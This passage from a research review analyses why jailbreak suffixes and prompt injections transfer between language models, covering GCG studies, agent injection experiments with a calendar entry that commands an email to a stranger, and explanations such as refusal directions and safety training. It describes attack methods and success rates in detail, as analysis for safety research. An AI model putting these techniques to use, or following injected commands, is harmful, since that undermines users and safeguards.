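Selection also helps reconcile the findings of Huang and colleagues with those of Meade and colleagues. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes that Huang and colleagues optimized for a single request worked broadly across requests and models. If the same share held for the searches of Meade and colleagues, a set of three suffixes would contain a broadly effective one at most 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). Most sets of three would then have a low mean, while a search through 50 suffixes would usually find a useful one. The share may well differ, because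 Meade and colleagues optimized each suffix on 25 requests at once.

A better search method does not always produce suffixes that transfer well. Xu and colleagues' improved attack, again using one suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B, raised the transfer rate on GPT-3.5 from 30% to 82%, but the rate was only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and 6% and 4% on the two Gemini models.

### The newest models tested

The newest models tested in these studies are GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

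Hofer and colleagues tested these models as agents, which use tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. They attacked the agents with prompt injections, which are commands hidden in material the agent will read. In one example, a user asks who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains a command to email a stranger. Software then checks whether the agent sent the email, so nobody has to judge the wording of an answer.

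To resist this attack, the agent has to disregard a command that did not come from its user. This differs from resisting a jailbreak, because safety training does not teach a model to refuse to send ordinary emails. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so the rates do not carry over directly to harmful requests.

GCG placed 15 optimized tokens before the hidden command and 15 after it, so the strings were not pure suffixes. On a set of office tasks, this succeeded about 14% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 3% when all 30 tokens were at the end. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for jailbreaks. In short trial searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the end was not the best position for the optimized tokens in any of 50 requests. Both results come from direct attacks rather than transferred ones, but they suggest that low rates for suffixes may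 understate what optimized strings can do elsewhere in a prompt.

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer on 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's command, using only strings that had worked at least once on the source model, Qwen3-4B. In the Llama-2 searches of Meade and colleagues, by contrast, a failure on the target could mean that the suffix had never worked. Selecting strings this way also raises the success rates. On Qwen3-4B, strings optimized for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time in this selection, compared with 23.0% across all 80 pairs in the main experiment.

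The single-task strings succeeded 24.7% of the time on Qwen3-32B and 21.7% on the reasoning version of the much larger Qwen3-235B. Strings optimized across many tasks had a lower success rate on the source model, 47.5%, but succeeded 36.0% and 22.3% of the time on the same two models. Some of these successes may not be due to the optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a plain command with no added tokens worked about 25% of the time in messaging tasks and 20% in banking tasks, and the transfer rates are not adjusted for such a baseline.

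The same strings mostly failed outside the Qwen family. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, transfer rates were below 2% for both the single-task strings and the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with rates of 1.9% for the single-task strings and 7.7% for the others. Because every string had worked on the source model, these low rates are better evidence that strings transfer poorly between model families than the earlier results from weak suffixes.

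GPT-5 was still vulnerable to direct attack. Hofer and colleagues had another copy of GPT-5 write injections in ordinary language and revise them based on the target's responses, which requires no access to the weights. The best version succeeded in 4.7% of runs and worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs within four attempts. Four single runs at 4.7% could succeed on at most 19% of the pairs, so an attempt must have counted as a success if any of its six test runs worked, giving the attacker up to 24 chances per pair. The injections never worked on GPT-5 in travel tasks, which the search had not included.

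## Why do suffixes transfer to some models and not to others?

How often a suffix transfers depends heavily on the target model, even when the suffixes were optimized on different models. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized suffixes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a slightly adapted GCG, then tested them on HarmBench's 200 requests. The table gives the mean success rate over three searches, in percent.

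| Target model | Optimized on Llama-3 | Optimized on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The targets rank in nearly the same order for both sources. Some of the spread in transfer rates may come from models that answer harmful requests even without a suffix, because the rates do not subtract a baseline. Still, an explanation of transfer has to account for the target's resistance as well as its relationship to the source.

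### Distillation

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Zou and colleagues suggested that distillation could explain why suffixes found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5, since attacks on image classifiers often transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. They cautioned that the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 might therefore mean that these models are less closely related to Vicuna, rather than that their safety training is better.

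They proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether the attack then worked better. One of their charts partly tests this. Of the source models it compares, LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs produced the suffixes with the highest average transfer rate. But the average covers a set of closed models, and the hypothesis predicts a rise on Claude in particular. The average would also have risen if the suffixes had worked better only on GPT-3.5, which would be evidence against the hypothesis.

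Later results show that attacks can transfer to GPT-3.5 even when the source model was not built to imitate it. Meta did not build its Llama chat models by imitating ChatGPT, but in tests by Yang and colleagues, strings optimized on them succeeded on about half of the requests to GPT-3.5. The same strings succeeded on only about 18% of requests to Vicuna, which was built to imitate ChatGPT.

An experiment by Meade and colleagues comes closer to the proposed test, though it had another purpose. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to make a copy, DistilLlama2-7B. They then tried suffixes from this copy and about twenty other sets of source models on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even the best source produced almost no transfer. The copy and the original started from the same weights, so they were more closely related than Vicuna and GPT-3.5. But Llama-2-7B-Chat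 is hard to jailbreak even with suffixes optimized directly on it, and distillation might still help against a less resistant model.

### Safety training

Meade and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how developers train models to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while preference optimization trains it on comparisons of better and worse answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). The open models that resisted transfer most strongly, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had all been trained for safety with preference optimization.

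DistilLlama2-7B provides the closest comparison, because it shares a base model with Llama-2-7B-Chat but had only supervised fine-tuning. It learned to refuse harmful requests without gaining Llama-2-7B-Chat's robustness to GCG. Without a suffix, the two models look almost equally safe. Across five sets of harmful requests, Llama Guard flagged an average of 0.2% of DistilLlama2-7B's answers and none of Llama-2-7B-Chat's. But when run directly on each model, GCG reached a high success rate on DistilLlama2-7B within the first few steps. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it progressed slowly, and its final success rates were low and varied widely between searches.

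Saferpaca-7B, fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 about safety, showed the same pattern. It gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of requests without a suffix, but it was easy to jailbreak with suffixes optimized on it, and many suffixes optimized on other models also worked.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of preference optimization, because Meta's safety training was also far more extensive than a single pass over copied answers. The amount of training may matter as much as the method.

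GPT-3.5 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that preference optimization prevents transfer. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, yet it is among the models to which suffixes transfer most readily, and Meade and colleagues themselves reproduced the transfer. Conversely, OpenChat-3.5 resisted transfer without preference optimization for safety. Qwen-2.5-3B's training included DPO, but suffixes transferred between requests more often on it than on the three other models that Ball and colleagues studied, including Vicuna, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

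One possible reason for the exceptions is that developers can use RLHF or DPO mainly to make answers more helpful, with little training on harmful requests.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Ball and colleagues take the activation at the end of the prompt, average it over a set of harmful requests, and subtract the average over a set of harmless ones:

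r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found earlier that adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

The dot product of an activation with r measures how strongly the activation points in the refusal direction. The suffix push is the amount by which a suffix lowers that number:

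suffix push = (activation without suffix · r) − (activation with suffix · r)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 2) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (1, 0), and an activation's dot product with r is its first number. If a suffix moves a request from (4, 1) to (1, 3), the push is 4 − 1 = 3. The second number changes by 2. This change is unrelated to r and is called the orthogonal shift. A different suffix that moves the request to (4, 6) changes the activation more, but its push is zero.

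Ball and colleagues tried each of their 10,000 suffixes per model on the 99 requests it was not optimized for, a total of 990,000 trials on each of four models. They used logistic regression to relate success to the suffix push, the orthogonal shift and the request's alignment with r before the suffix. The regression accounted for other reasons that some requests are easier and some suffixes stronger. Each figure below is the change in the log-odds of success when one measurement rises by a standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

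| Trials | Suffix push | Request's alignment with r | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, across requests | +3.05 | −1.29 | +0.29 |
| Vicuna, across requests | +3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2, across requests | +3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, across requests | +1.06 | −0.18 (not significant) | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 | +1.34 | −1.26 | +0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 | −0.99 (not significant) | −1.64 (not significant) | +1.59 (not significant) |

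A larger push is associated with more success on all four models. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, which is positive on some models and negative on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explains less than 5% of the variation by itself.

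Most of this evidence concerns transfer across requests on a single model. Only the last two rows concern transfer across models, and they cover one pair, with 9,900 trials in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked more often on Qwen when they produced a larger push there. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, successes were so rare that the regression found no significant effects.

Huang and colleagues found earlier that a penalty based on the refusal direction improves transfer, which suggests that the link is more than a correlation. But the suffix push explains less about transfer across models than its large coefficients suggest. Ball and colleagues measure it on the target model with the suffix already in place, so it describes how a successful suffix affects that model. It does not explain why a string optimized on Llama 3.2 would move Qwen's activations away from refusal.

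Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Similarity between the two models cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Qwen may be easier to break, or a suffix that can break the more resistant Llama 3.2 may also be stronger on other models. One pair of models is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Overfitting to the source model

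A search can also fit its source models too closely. Zou and colleagues tracked the transfer rate during their search on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. In the first half, the loss fell steeply and the suffix worked more and more often on closed models. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the transfer rate began to fall. They describe this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which later changes fit the suffix to quirks of the source models. This pattern comes from only one search, but if it is common, the 2023 rates somewhat understate how well GCG suffixes could transfer, because the team kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models.

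Yang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the search objective, which rewards one exact opening to the model's answer. A jailbroken model might begin its answer another way, and models differ in their usual wording and formatting. Requiring the exact opening can therefore lead the search to suffixes that work only on the source model. When the team loosened the requirement, the average success rate over seven target models rose from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama-3 as the source, and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama-2.

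The new strings also worked better on the source models, so reduced overfitting doesn't explain all of the improvement. With Llama-3 as the source, the success rate on the source rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, and the average transfer rate rose roughly in proportion, staying just under 60% of the source rate. With Llama-2, the transfer rate rose from 40% to 64% of the source rate, which is stronger evidence that the original objective had overfit the strings to their source. The new strings still failed most of the time on resistant targets, with average success rates of at most 17% on GPT-4 Turbo and 16% on Gemma-7B.

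In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report that poorly optimized suffixes can transfer better to new requests than well-optimized ones. They tested 15 suffixes on Mistral-7B, each with 29 requests it was not made for. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the rest. They suggest that the low-loss suffixes had overfitted to their original requests, which is different from overfitting to a model.

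The comparison is weak evidence for either kind of overfitting. The overall success rate was 51.3%, which implies that only three of the 15 suffixes were in the high-loss group, and one of those three reached 93.1%. The suffixes also came from five source models, whose losses may not be comparable. In a separate test with suffixes optimized on Mistral-7B itself, success on new requests did not fall as the search went on, and was 30% after 10 steps and 36% after 500.

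### Similarity between models

A suffix that exploits one model might also work on another that processes harmful requests in similar ways, but results within model families are mixed. Suffixes from Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and Hofer and colleagues' strings transferred within the Qwen3 family but rarely outside it. Meade and colleagues, however, found no reliable transfer between two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, although many of those suffixes were weak even on their source model.

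Wertheizer and colleagues measured similarity directly, mainly with centered kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same set of requests internally. It is near 1 if requests that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Among 26 pairs of models from the same family, similarity and transfer had a rank correlation of +0.91, where +1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Among pairs from different families, the correlation was −0.34, so suffixes tended to transfer slightly less between more similar models.

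The high correlation within families may arise largely because the Mistral models in the sample are easier to break than the Llama-like ones. Fifteen of the 26 pairs are Mistral models, with similarity scores that all round to 1.00, and ten are from a group of Llama-like models with scores as low as 0.92. The Mistral group includes some very vulnerable models, such as NeuralChat-7B, on which suffixes from every source succeeded at least 60% of the time. The Llama group includes Llama-3-8B, which resisted nearly all suffixes. The team left out one Mistral model, Hermes-2, because far fewer suffixes transferred to it than from it. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78.

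AnchorRep, a defense, tests more directly whether similarity between models matters for transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to represent harmful requests less like another model does, and the success rate of transferred suffixes fell from about 36% to 1%. But the training also moved harmful requests toward refusal. When the team dropped the part that reduced similarity and kept the rest, the transfer rate was zero, although the model also refused many more harmless requests. Reducing similarity was therefore not necessary to stop the transfer.

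### Patches and filters

A suffix can fail on a closed model because of something outside the model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface often returned no answer, apparently because a filter had blocked the prompt before it reached the model. They saw no such filter in the developer API. The filter probably does not explain the low transfer rate on Claude 2, because the team controlled the sampling temperature in that test, which suggests that they used the API.

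They did not expect filters to offer lasting protection, because attackers had defeated comparable detectors for image classifiers by targeting the detector and the classifier together. A filter can still lower a measured transfer rate if the suffix was optimized without accounting for the filter.

Developers can change a model or its filters after an attack is published, which makes later tests harder to interpret. Meade and colleagues found little transfer to GPT-4, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had patched the model or added a filter, whether their suffixes were weaker, or whether the model had always been resistant.

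Patches and filters cannot fully explain why transfer rates vary, because the rates vary just as widely among open models. Researchers run these models on their own machines, with fixed weights and no hidden filter, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B still resist most transferred suffixes. GPT-3.5 remained vulnerable to new suffixes after OpenAI blocked the published ones.
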